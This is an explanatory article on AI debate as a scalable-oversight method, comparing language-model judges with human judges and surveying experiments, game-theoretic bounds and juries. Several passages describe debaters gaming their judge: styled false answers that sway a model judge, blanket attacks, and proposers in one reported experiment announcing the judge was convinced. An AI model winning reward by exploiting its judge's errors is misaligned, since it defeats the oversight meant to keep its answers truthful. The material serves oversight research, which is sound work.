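# Language-model judges as stand-ins for human judges in AI debate

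## How AI debate works and why a model replaces the human judge

AI debate is a method of training AI systems in which two of them argue over the answer to a question and a judge picks the winner. It is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human judge. In most experiments since then, a language model has served as a stand-in for the human judge. Training pushes the debaters towards whatever wins the model's verdict, which may be the truth, what people find convincing, or something that appeals only to a peculiarity of the model. Much of the research on debate tries to distinguish these possibilities.

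### The debate game

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further point that it expects to change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only the branch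 that two strong opponents chose to contest. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's move but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score.

Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the hope is that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

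There is also a mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, the judge computes H(q) and can settle only problems in the class P. If one AI may offer a supporting argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

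Counting the primes below an enormous number shows how debate works. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, she must be wrong about at least one of the halves, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains one number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The proof assumes that the judge gets the last check right, so a model that replaces the human judge must get it right too.

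In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experimenters assign one debater the correct answer, known as the ground truth, and the other a wrong one, so that they can compare the judge's verdict with the ground truth. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the two match. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

### Reward, and the consultancy baseline

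In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In debate training, the judge's verdict is the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used a Gemini model for both sides of the debate. As proposer, the model writes a solution to a maths problem, and as critic, it attacks that solution in a short text with a word limit of between 50 and 150. A smaller Gemini model then votes eight times on whether the proposer wins. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards from both roles are used to update the same underlying model, which is what self-play means here.

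The judge in that experiment is frozen, meaning that the researchers never update it while the debaters train. An AI model's verdicts supply the reward, so the method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When an automatic check can supply the reward, as with a maths problem whose answer is known, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and need no judge. The DeepMind team chose maths so that they could measure the judge's errors, but in their main debate experiments they did not use the correct answers to calculate the reward.

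To measure what the opponent contributes to a debate, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues to the judge for one of two answers, assigned at random. The judge can ask questions but hears no rebuttal. The researchers meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to maximise the predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF teaches a model to sound right even when it is wrong. Consultancy recreates this problem by making the expert defend the wrong answer half the time. In their experiment, people played every role, and only the experts could read the short story in question,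 which created information asymmetry. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that this even chance of a wrong answer probably makes consultancy too easy to beat, since an ordinary assistant may well be right more than half the time. They therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and found that their model judges were just as likely to accept its answer when it had chosen wrongly.

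*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tests how much rebuttals add by using another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and single consultancy, so a good part of debate's advantage in that experiment came simply from the judge hearing both sides. Judge accuracy still rose by 4 percentage points as training made the debaters better at winning, but showed no such rise as the consultants improved.

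### Why people cannot supply the reward themselves

Human verdicts on debates are slow to collect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid participants $4.50 each to judge one debate about a detective story in a session of about 15 minutes. After exclusions they had 369 verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from first pilots to final results, which covered 413 debates and consultancies.

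Reinforcement learning needs many more verdicts. A fairly modest hypothetical run of 100 training steps, with 500 debates in each, would need 50,000. At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, these would cost $225,000 and take 12,500 hours, and collecting eight votes per debate would multiply both figures by eight. A practised annotator would be quicker, since the 15 minutes per verdict also covered a practice round and questionnaires. But training would still have to wait for verdicts, because each step usually needs them before the next can begin, and researchers want to repeat the whole run with different settings. Human judges are also hard to reuse. A verdict from someone who already knows the story reveals little about whether the debate was informative, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story.

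Collecting human verdicts in advance does not solve this problem, because the debaters change as they train and may start winning with tactics that no annotator has seen. Arnesen and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts from two earlier studies with different debaters, then used it to reward a new model. Michael and colleagues' 2023 research agenda therefore has people continue to supervise the AI judge as the debaters improve.

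Irving and colleagues had anticipated the shortage. They proposed training a model to predict the human verdict, letting it decide most debates, and checking it by having the model and a person judge the same debate. They thought this would be practical because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. That expectation is reasonable, but it means that a model weaker than the debaters determines their reward.

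### The first stand-in

The first stand-in judge was far simpler than a language model. Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with a small digit-classifying neural network as the judge. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. At the start, one debater claims the true digit and the other claims a false one. They then take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, up to a total of six, or four in a harder version. They cannot falsify a pixel, though the liar can choose pixels that mislead. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

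The researchers trained this judge beforehand on images cut down to a few randomly chosen pixels, then held it fixed. On random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six and 48.2 per cent when it saw four. When two opponents picked the pixels, the true digit won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters used search rather than learning, running 10,000 trial continuations against the judge before each move. The liar usually lost, even though it had full access to the judge and could try all nine false digits, winning if any one of them succeeded.

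Some of that gain comes from the rules, because the judge chooses between the two digits the debaters have committed to, whereas on random pixels it chose among ten. Irving and colleagues also ran a version without the commitment, in which the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest side then won 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. These figures are more comparable with the baseline, and they show an improvement about half as large as the one with commitment for six pixels and a third as large for four.

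In debate, the liar's successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered. The likely cause is the ban on revealing black pixels, since the simplest way to refute an 8 is to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. This is a very small-scale example of judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

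The experiment used no human verdicts. The judge learned from the true labels of the images, so it gave the right answer as far as a handful of pixels allows, which may differ from what a person would say on seeing them. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, acknowledged this and looked forward to replacing models that "metaphorically represent humans" with human judges or models trained on sparse human judgements. The researchers chose not to train the judge and debaters together, because that would require the true answer at the time of the debate, and debate is meant to remove that requirement. Later image experiments did retrain the judge.

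### Kinds of stand-in and what they are for

Some stand-in judges learn from human verdicts, as the 2018 paper proposed. Others, like the digit classifier, learn from known answers. Most are not trained to judge debates. Researchers instead describe the task to an existing language model in a prompt. Michael and colleagues leave open whether a future AI judge should learn to predict the correct answer, the confidence that human judges stated, or a mixture. A judge that learns from human verdicts also learns from human mistakes. One that learns from correct answers may come to rely on what it already knows and pay little attention to the debate. Michael and colleagues think human verdicts might reduce that risk. A prompted judge keeps the habits it picked up in general training.

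Model judges also have different uses, one of which is to supply the reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answer better after a debate than after a consultancy or after reading the answer alone. Another use is to test a protocol cheaply before anyone trains on it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran several protocols on nine tasks, with about five million model calls, and used models as judges to cut costs and iterate faster.

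Researchers can also use a stand-in to predict what people will decide. Liu and colleagues wanted debates in which jargon, padding and similar devices would sway human judges, so they first had six language models judge each doctored debate. They kept a debate only if the device moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. In the human trial, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but the only doctored debates people saw were those that had passed the screen, so the trial can't show how much the screening helped. A stand-in used for prediction has to agree with people even where they are wrong, whereas one that supplies reward would ideally avoid their mistakes.

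Most published experiments use prompted judges, and their results may not hold for a judge trained on human verdicts, let alone for people. Language models' usual training favours answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspected that judging debates is less familiar to the models, so a judge trained for the task might behave differently. They recommended testing this and running human judges for comparison. How well a model stands in for human judges also matters for safety arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and one of its key assumptions is that "(simulated) human inputs" reward correct answers reliably enough.

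*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with prompted models as judges, using 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 model verdicts on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the models, the effect varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Debate had less to correct in these two models, which already had most of the answers right, whereas about half the people began, by design, with a false belief about the topic. Even allowing for that, a team that had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might well have dropped a method that improved people's accuracy.

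## What debaters are rewarded for: truth, human verdicts or the judge's errors

Three scores can describe a finished debate. Let d be the whole exchange, consisting of the question, the proposer's answer, and everything the proposer and the critic wrote. T(d) is 1 if the proposer's answer is correct and 0 if not. H(d) is the chance that a person who reads d sides with the proposer, and J(d) is the chance that the stand-in judge does. The DeepMind team had a Gemini model vote eight times on each maths debate, and the share of votes for the proposer was an estimate of J(d).

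T depends only on the answer, whereas H and J also depend on how the two sides argue. A better-written defence of a wrong answer leaves T at 0 but may raise H and J. H also varies with which people judge, what they know and how long they have, so anyone who wants to reproduce human judgment has to choose a group of people first.

During training, the proposer's expected reward is J(d) and the critic's is 1 − J(d). T and H are not part of the reward, so they affect the debaters only as far as J matches them. Judge accuracy measures how well J matches T, and human agreement measures how well it matches H.

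### How far the model can move the result

Training against J leads at best to the equilibrium of J, and may not reach it. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest opponents, and then lose to one. They hoped that both sides would tell the truth at equilibrium in a game with a human judge, whose scores are H. Whether this would also hold for a stand-in judge depends on how far apart the equilibria of H and J can be.

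Let s be a strategy for the proposer, meaning a rule for what to write at every point, and let c be a strategy for the critic. Since the debaters may act partly at random, s and c together produce a range of possible debates. J(s, c) is the average of J(d) over that range. The value of the game is the best score that the proposer can secure against a critic who replies as well as possible:

V(J) = max over s of min over c of J(s, c)

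V(H) is the same quantity with H in place of J. Let δ be the largest difference between J(d) and H(d) over all debates d that the two players could reach. Then V(J) and V(H) differ by at most δ. The proof has three steps.

1. For every s and c, J(s, c) ≤ H(s, c) + δ, because the inequality holds for each single debate and so for the average.
2. Fix s, and let c be the critic's best strategy under H. By step 1, this c holds the proposer's score under J to at most δ above the minimum under H. The critic's best strategy under J does at least as well, so the minimum under J is at most the minimum under H plus δ.
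3. Step 2 holds for every s, including the proposer's best strategy under J, so V(J) ≤ V(H) + δ. Exchanging J and H throughout gives V(H) ≤ V(J) + δ.

Two games can have nearly the same value and still reward different answers, so bounding the change in the game's value does not show that the best answer stays the same. If the proposer commits to an answer at the beginning, the same proof applies to the rest of the game after each answer, so replacing H with J changes the value of each answer by at most δ. The best answer's margin is its lead over the runner-up under H. Replacing H with J narrows this margin by at most 2δ, so the proposer's best answer stays the same if the margin is larger than 2δ. If the margin is 2δ or smaller, a judge could score every debate about the best answer δ too low and every debate about the runner-up δ too high, as long as the scores stay between 0 and 1, and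 the runner-up would then draw level or win.

Nobody can measure δ directly for debates in ordinary language, because there are too many reachable debates to check. Researchers instead measure the average gap on a sample, which can be small even if the gap is very large on a rare kind of debate. Training also changes which debates occur. If no debate becomes more than k times as common as it was in the sample, the average gap can grow by a factor of at most k, but k may be large because debaters repeat whatever wins.

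### A worked game

A small example shows how badly an average can mislead. The proposer moves first and has three options: an honest answer, a plain false answer, or a false answer in a special style. The style could be almost anything that sways the model and leaves people cold. In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, proposers without an opponent took to announcing that the judge was convinced. The critic sees the proposer's move and chooses between two replies, A and B. These are the proposer's scores:

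| Proposer's move | H after reply A | H after reply B | J after reply A | J after reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Plain false answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Styled false answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Reply B is always better for the critic. Given that reply, human judges make the honest answer worth 0.7 to the proposer and either false answer worth 0.2, so the proposer answers honestly. With the model as judge, the honest answer is still worth 0.7, but the styled false answer is worth 0.8, so the equilibrium moves to that answer.

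Suppose the styled answer appears in 1 per cent of the debates on which a researcher compares the model with people. The gap between J and H is 0.6 in those debates and zero in the rest, so the average gap is 0.006, and the model and the majority of people would favour the same side in 99 per cent of the debates. After training, every debate contains the styled answer, so the average gap rises to 0.6. A proposer that wins 80 per cent of its debates with the model as judge would win 20 per cent if people judged them.

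The value of the game rose by 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8, well within the limit of 0.6. The answer changed because the honest answer's margin under H was 0.5. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the model's scores differ from people's by less than 0.25 on every reachable debate.

Better replies can make the proposer honest again even if the model's largest error remains. If the critic gets a third reply that exposes the style, the styled answer scores 0.2 after that reply and the honest answer scores 0.75. A plain false answer has no style to expose, so the critic still uses reply B against it. The styled answer is now worth 0.2 and the honest answer is still worth 0.7, so the proposer returns to honesty. The model would still score the styled answer 0.6 too high after replies A and B, but a good critic now uses the third reply against it.

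The critic has to find the exposing reply during training, though not every time. If it finds that reply with probability p and otherwise gives reply B, the styled answer scores 0.8 − 0.6p on average, which is below 0.7 when p exceeds one in six. Buhl and colleagues treat this kind of search as a separate condition, so their argument for debate depends on guarantees about exploration as well as good human input.

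A critic may also discover a reply that works against everything, such as a confident claim that the solution contains a subtle error. Suppose that, in place of the exposing reply, the critic gains a blanket attack that lowers every score to 0.1. It will use this attack every time, all three of the proposer's moves will be worth 0.1, and the proposer will have no incentive to answer honestly. If the blanket attack lowers the honest answer to 0.3 and both false answers to 0.1, the incentive survives. This table gives the value of each move under J in all four versions of the game:

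| Proposer's move | Replies A and B only | With the exposing reply | With a blanket attack to 0.1 | With a blanket attack to 0.3 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Styled false answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last version, the judge rejects the honest answer 70 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is only 30 per cent once the proposer is honest. The proposer still learns to give the right answer, which is what its developers want from a system that will later answer questions without a debate. For this purpose, the order of the scores matters more than their level. But the honest answer now leads by only 0.2, so a further error of 0.1 in each direction would cancel its lead.

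### Errors the model inherits and errors it adds

The total error of a stand-in on a single debate splits into two parts:

J(d) − T(d) = [H(d) − T(d)] + [J(d) − H(d)]

The first bracket is people's error, and the second is the difference between the model's verdict and theirs. In the worked game, after reply B, the styled false answer gets 0.8 when the truth is 0. People account for 0.2 of this error, and the model adds the other 0.6. The honest answer gets 0.7 when the truth is 1. This error of 0.3 comes entirely from people, and the model reproduces it.

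A model may inherit an error such as the sensitivity to rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues measured. Comparing the model with people can't reveal this error, because the two agree on the debates it affects. Finding it requires questions with known answers or more careful human judges. The second bracket can also have the opposite sign to the first when the model gets right what people get wrong, which a test of agreement with people counts as a fault.

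The errors a model judge adds can be quite basic. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates on logic puzzles from the ProntoQA dataset in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, and the judge had failed to act on it. Without human verdicts on the same transcripts, we can't be certain that people would have done better, but a judge's one task in debate is to follow up flaws that someone has already pointed out.

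Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, identifies a more general fault in judges that assess an answer without a correct one to compare it with. Training a language model on its own verdicts assumes that its verdict on an answer it is shown tracks correctness. Zhou argues that this assumption fails structurally, so training makes answers more convincing to the judge without making them more correct. A critic might supply some of the missing scrutiny, but only if the judge gives the criticism due weight.

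*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a research project, aims to model how people actually judge debates rather than how an ideal judge would. One test moves an advantage from one side of a debate to the other and checks whether the winner changes. Using such a model as the source of reward would reward debaters for exploiting human errors.

### When a careful judge is still not enough

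Even a perfect copy of a careful judge can reward a wrong answer. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate as a mathematical game and ask when its equilibria give true answers. They measure each answer's distance from the truth and call a debate truth-promoting if that distance is zero in every equilibrium. By default they consider the worst case, so a debate that only usually produces a true answer does not qualify.

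Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as part of the rules of the game rather than as a player. The judge's habits determine which arguments are allowed, when the debate ends, what the judge checks, and how the reward is divided. On this view, replacing a person with a model means the debaters play a different game, even if the written instructions stay the same. Kovařík and Carey also point out that some debates may be so biased that an honest debater cannot convince the judge, however many arguments they make.

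Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, which they based on the 2018 digit experiment. The world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Each debater states an answer, and then the two take turns revealing N features each. The judge can check one feature, so a debater gains nothing by lying about one. The judge then makes the best estimate it can from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer wins. The judge's only fault is limited patience. It knows how likely each possible world was at the start and updates correctly on everything it hears.

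Feature debate promotes the truth if the quantity depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does, and the judge's estimate will be exactly right. This can fail with N + 1 relevant features. Suppose the features record many fair coin tosses, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the first N + 1 coins landed heads and 0 otherwise. A judge who has seen only N of these coins must still estimate one half, because the last coin decides the answer. If one debater reveals N of them and the other reveals only irrelevant coins, the estimate stays at one half. Both debaters therefore do best to answer "one half", even though the correct answer is always 0 or 1.

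A stand-in that matched the judge exactly would inherit this gap between H and T, which has nothing to do with prejudice or rhetoric. A language model might instead narrow the gap, because it can read a much longer debate than a person would put up with, and a larger N helps in feature debate. The coin example is an extreme case, however, because partial evidence is useless in it. Kovařík and Carey's ideal judge also makes none of the reasoning errors that debaters can exploit in real judges.

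### Noise, systematic error and juries

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as a source that gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. A debate procedure consults this source at particular points. If the answers are merely noisy, the procedure can correct for the noise by asking enough times. If people are systematically wrong about a question, asking again produces the same mistake, so the procedure has to remain safe despite a certain amount of error, which Irving calls ε. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. That question is pressing because one rare style was enough to change the outcome of the worked game.

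In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots when the judge's errors are systematic. Voudouris proposed replacing the single judge with a jury of people as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members' errors are fairly independent, but it can amplify errors they share. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes the case at greater length. Carro and colleagues summarise it as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Voudouris and co-authors also stress that good average performance is not enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims that debaters could steer towards.

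Suppose that in the worked game three judges vote independently and decide by majority, and the critic still chooses between replies A and B. If each judge votes for the honest answer with probability 0.7, it wins the majority with probability 0.784. If the special style sways only one judge, who votes for the styled answer with probability 0.8 while the others do so with probability 0.2, that answer wins with probability 0.296, and honesty is again the better choice. If the style sways all three, the styled answer wins with probability 0.896, so the false answer is safer than it would be before a single judge, where it wins with probability 0.8. Using judges with different weaknesses doesn't guarantee that honesty is the better choice, since trained debaters will search for a style that sways two of them.

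*SLMJury (2026)*, a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. Let K judges each err with probability ε, used here simply as an error rate, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the combined error is then proportional to

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Adding judges reduces the variance in inverse proportion to their number if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but not at all if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In the experiments, the best jury of three was only slightly more accurate than the best single judge (89.61 per cent against 89.55 per cent), because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

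Using models from different companies doesn't solve this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with each item annotated by 100 people. Together, the nine models gave about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, a correlation of roughly 0.44 would cause this loss. Neither study had its judges rule on a debate between two opposing sides, and nobody was trying to exploit them, whereas training would reward a debater for finding the errors that the judges share.

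Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates. For human juries, the best method was a vote that gave more weight to confident jurors, with which accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. That gain of 19.5 points is only slightly larger than the 16.3 points for single human judges. None of the methods significantly improved the accuracy of language-model panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

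One reason for this appeared when the researchers let the model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. When the rules required agreement, the rates were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. The researchers had given some judges a correct belief about the topic beforehand and others a false one. In the panels of identical models, minority judges with the correct belief abandoned a right answer more often than minority judges with the false belief adopted one. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, and the reversal was clear with seven judges. This supports using diverse juries, but the mixed panels varied both the models and their personas, so either could explain the difference. The debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for claims that the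 jury would get wrong, so the experiment measured average performance and did not test the worst case.

### Can a model learn to judge honestly?

The alternative to correcting for human error is to train a judge that does not learn it. Researchers disagree about whether training can produce a model that judges honestly, meaning that it gives its best estimate of which side is right rather than predicting what people would decide.

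Training a judge only on human verdicts favours predicting those verdicts over judging honestly. An honest judge and a predictor give the same verdict on debates that people judge correctly, so those debates can't distinguish them. The predictor fits better on debates that people get wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of people side with a false answer. A common training objective penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded verdict. A predictor that gives the false answer a probability of 0.7 then has an average penalty of 0.61, while an honest judge that gives it 0.1 has an average penalty of 1.64. More data would favour the predictor more strongly.

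Optimists reply that debate narrows the judge's task. Training a model to answer any question honestly is hard, but the judge only has to choose between two answers, and in a long debate perhaps only to settle one simple claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. If people hardly ever err on the claims that reach the judge, H and T nearly coincide on those claims, and it matters little which of them the model has learned.

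Sceptics answer that this moves the problem to the judge without solving it. The question "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" has only two possible replies, but answering it in general can require a full understanding of what people value. A model of how people judge would be very useful for that, so training may well produce a judge that contains such a model and uses it to give verdicts. The original problem, that a system may predict what humans would say instead of answering honestly, then returns in the judge's verdicts.

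Ground-truth labels help up to a point. In the 2023 experiment on short stories, a judge trained on the experimenters' answers would have been penalized for copying the human judges' errors. But people also wrote those answers, so a model that predicts what well-informed people would say fits the labels as well as an honest judge does. The two differ only on questions that even well-informed people get wrong. Debate is supposed to help with those questions, but nobody has labels for them.

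The theorems about debate assume that the debaters are capable and want to win, not that they want the truth. They also assume that the judge decides correctly. It is fairly natural to assume that a human judge tries to, but much less so for an AI judge. One proposal is to use the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next. Critics object that no existing model is fully aligned, so each generation would pass on its faults and perhaps add more. Defenders think the faults could either grow or shrink over generations, since a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on those.

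The earlier bound gives a rough estimate of how far judges could drift from people under this proposal. If the first judge differs from people by at most δ on any reachable debate, and each later judge differs from the one before it by at most δ, then the nth judge could differ from people by as much as nδ. The guarantee in the worked game required a gap of less than 0.25, so with δ = 0.03 it would hold for eight generations but could fail at the ninth. Correcting old errors would slow or reverse this drift, provided that someone can still tell which verdicts were wrong.

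## Training a judge on human debate verdicts

Most debate experiments prompt a language model to act as the judge. The main exception is the work of Arnesen and colleagues at New York University, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, meaning that they continued the finished model's training on a small, specialised set of examples. They then kept this judge fixed and used its verdicts to train a much smaller model to debate. This is close to what Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, but it omits the human checks they wanted on the model that predicts human verdicts.

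### The verdicts

Some of the verdicts came from Michael and colleagues. People argued in 154 of their debates and 96 of their consultancies, GPT-4 argued in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies, and people judged every session. Only 19 people took part: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The judge saw only short extracts that the debaters chose from the story and the software marked as genuine.

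After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm makes honest reporting the best policy. Suppose a judge is really 80 per cent sure. Reporting 80 per cent earns −0.72 on average before the time penalty, whereas reporting 95 per cent earns −0.92, because a confident mistake costs so much more.

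When judges of debates between people picked the wrong answer, the researchers recorded the reasons, often several for one mistake. In 38 per cent of these cases the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. In 46 per cent the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A model trained on the verdicts gets only the transcript and the winner's name, with no explanation of why a judge was wrong or record of whether the judge was careful or distracted.

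Arnesen and colleagues combined these sessions with human verdicts from Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were language models. The resulting training set held 1,611 transcripts, 851 of debates and 760 of consultancies. Most probably came from Khan and colleagues, since Michael and colleagues had recorded only 413 sessions. Each transcript came with the side a person had chosen and that person's confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent. Roughly 10 per cent of the verdicts were probably wrong.

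Arnesen and colleagues used only the first round of speeches from Khan and colleagues' consultancies, but the human verdicts available as labels came after the third round. The model therefore had to predict some verdicts that rested partly on speeches it never saw. Arnesen and colleagues defend this by citing Khan and colleagues' finding that judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one.

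### Why GPT-4-Turbo needed training

The team had first tried GPT-4-Turbo without extra training. Its stated confidences were too high, and it sided too readily with a lone consultant.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two judges rule on the same 200 debates and always choose the same winners, but state different confidences:

| Debates | Correct verdicts | Overconfident judge's confidence | Calibrated judge's confidence |
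|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear ones | 75 | 95% | 75% |
| 100 close ones | 55 | 85% | 55% |

Both judges are right 65 per cent of the time. The overconfident judge's confidence is 20 points too high on the clear debates and 30 points too high on the close ones. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 25 points, or 0.25. The calibrated judge's error is zero. Michael and colleagues measured an error of 0.11 for their human judges when people debated and 0.17 when people acted as consultants. Those judges were consistently overconfident when they reported more than 90 per cent confidence.

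Calibration matters for training because the judge's confidence is used as the reward. If the judge is 99 per cent confident after either a decent speech or an excellent one, both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the excellent one.

The over-agreement affected the comparison with consultancy. Untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants defended the right answer in only half the sessions. Even if it accepted every right answer, it must have accepted at least 44 per cent of the wrong ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 78 per cent. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time, so its accuracy with them must have been below 60 per cent. A member of the New York team called that judge "way too exploitable" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Low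 accuracy in consultancy makes debate look better by comparison, so a judge without this bias gives a fairer test.

### Reading confidence from the debaters' names

The fine-tuned judge answers in a fixed form, such as "Debater_A | 91%". A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the judge is about to write A or B in the debater's name, and it gives A a probability of 0.63 and B a probability of 0.35, with the remaining 0.02 spread over other tokens. Its confidence in A is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.35), or about 64 per cent. The percentage the judge then writes may be quite different.

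Arnesen and colleagues trained the model to write that percentage, but they got the best calibration from the probabilities it assigned to the names. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict people's verdicts, so if people choose A in 64 per cent of similar transcripts, the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.64. On debates and consultancies held back from training, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original.

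### Training the debaters

The debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, that another company had adapted to read very long texts. It read the whole story, while the judge saw only the debaters' speeches and the extracts they quoted. Each debate had two rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time in each round, so neither could answer the other until the second round.

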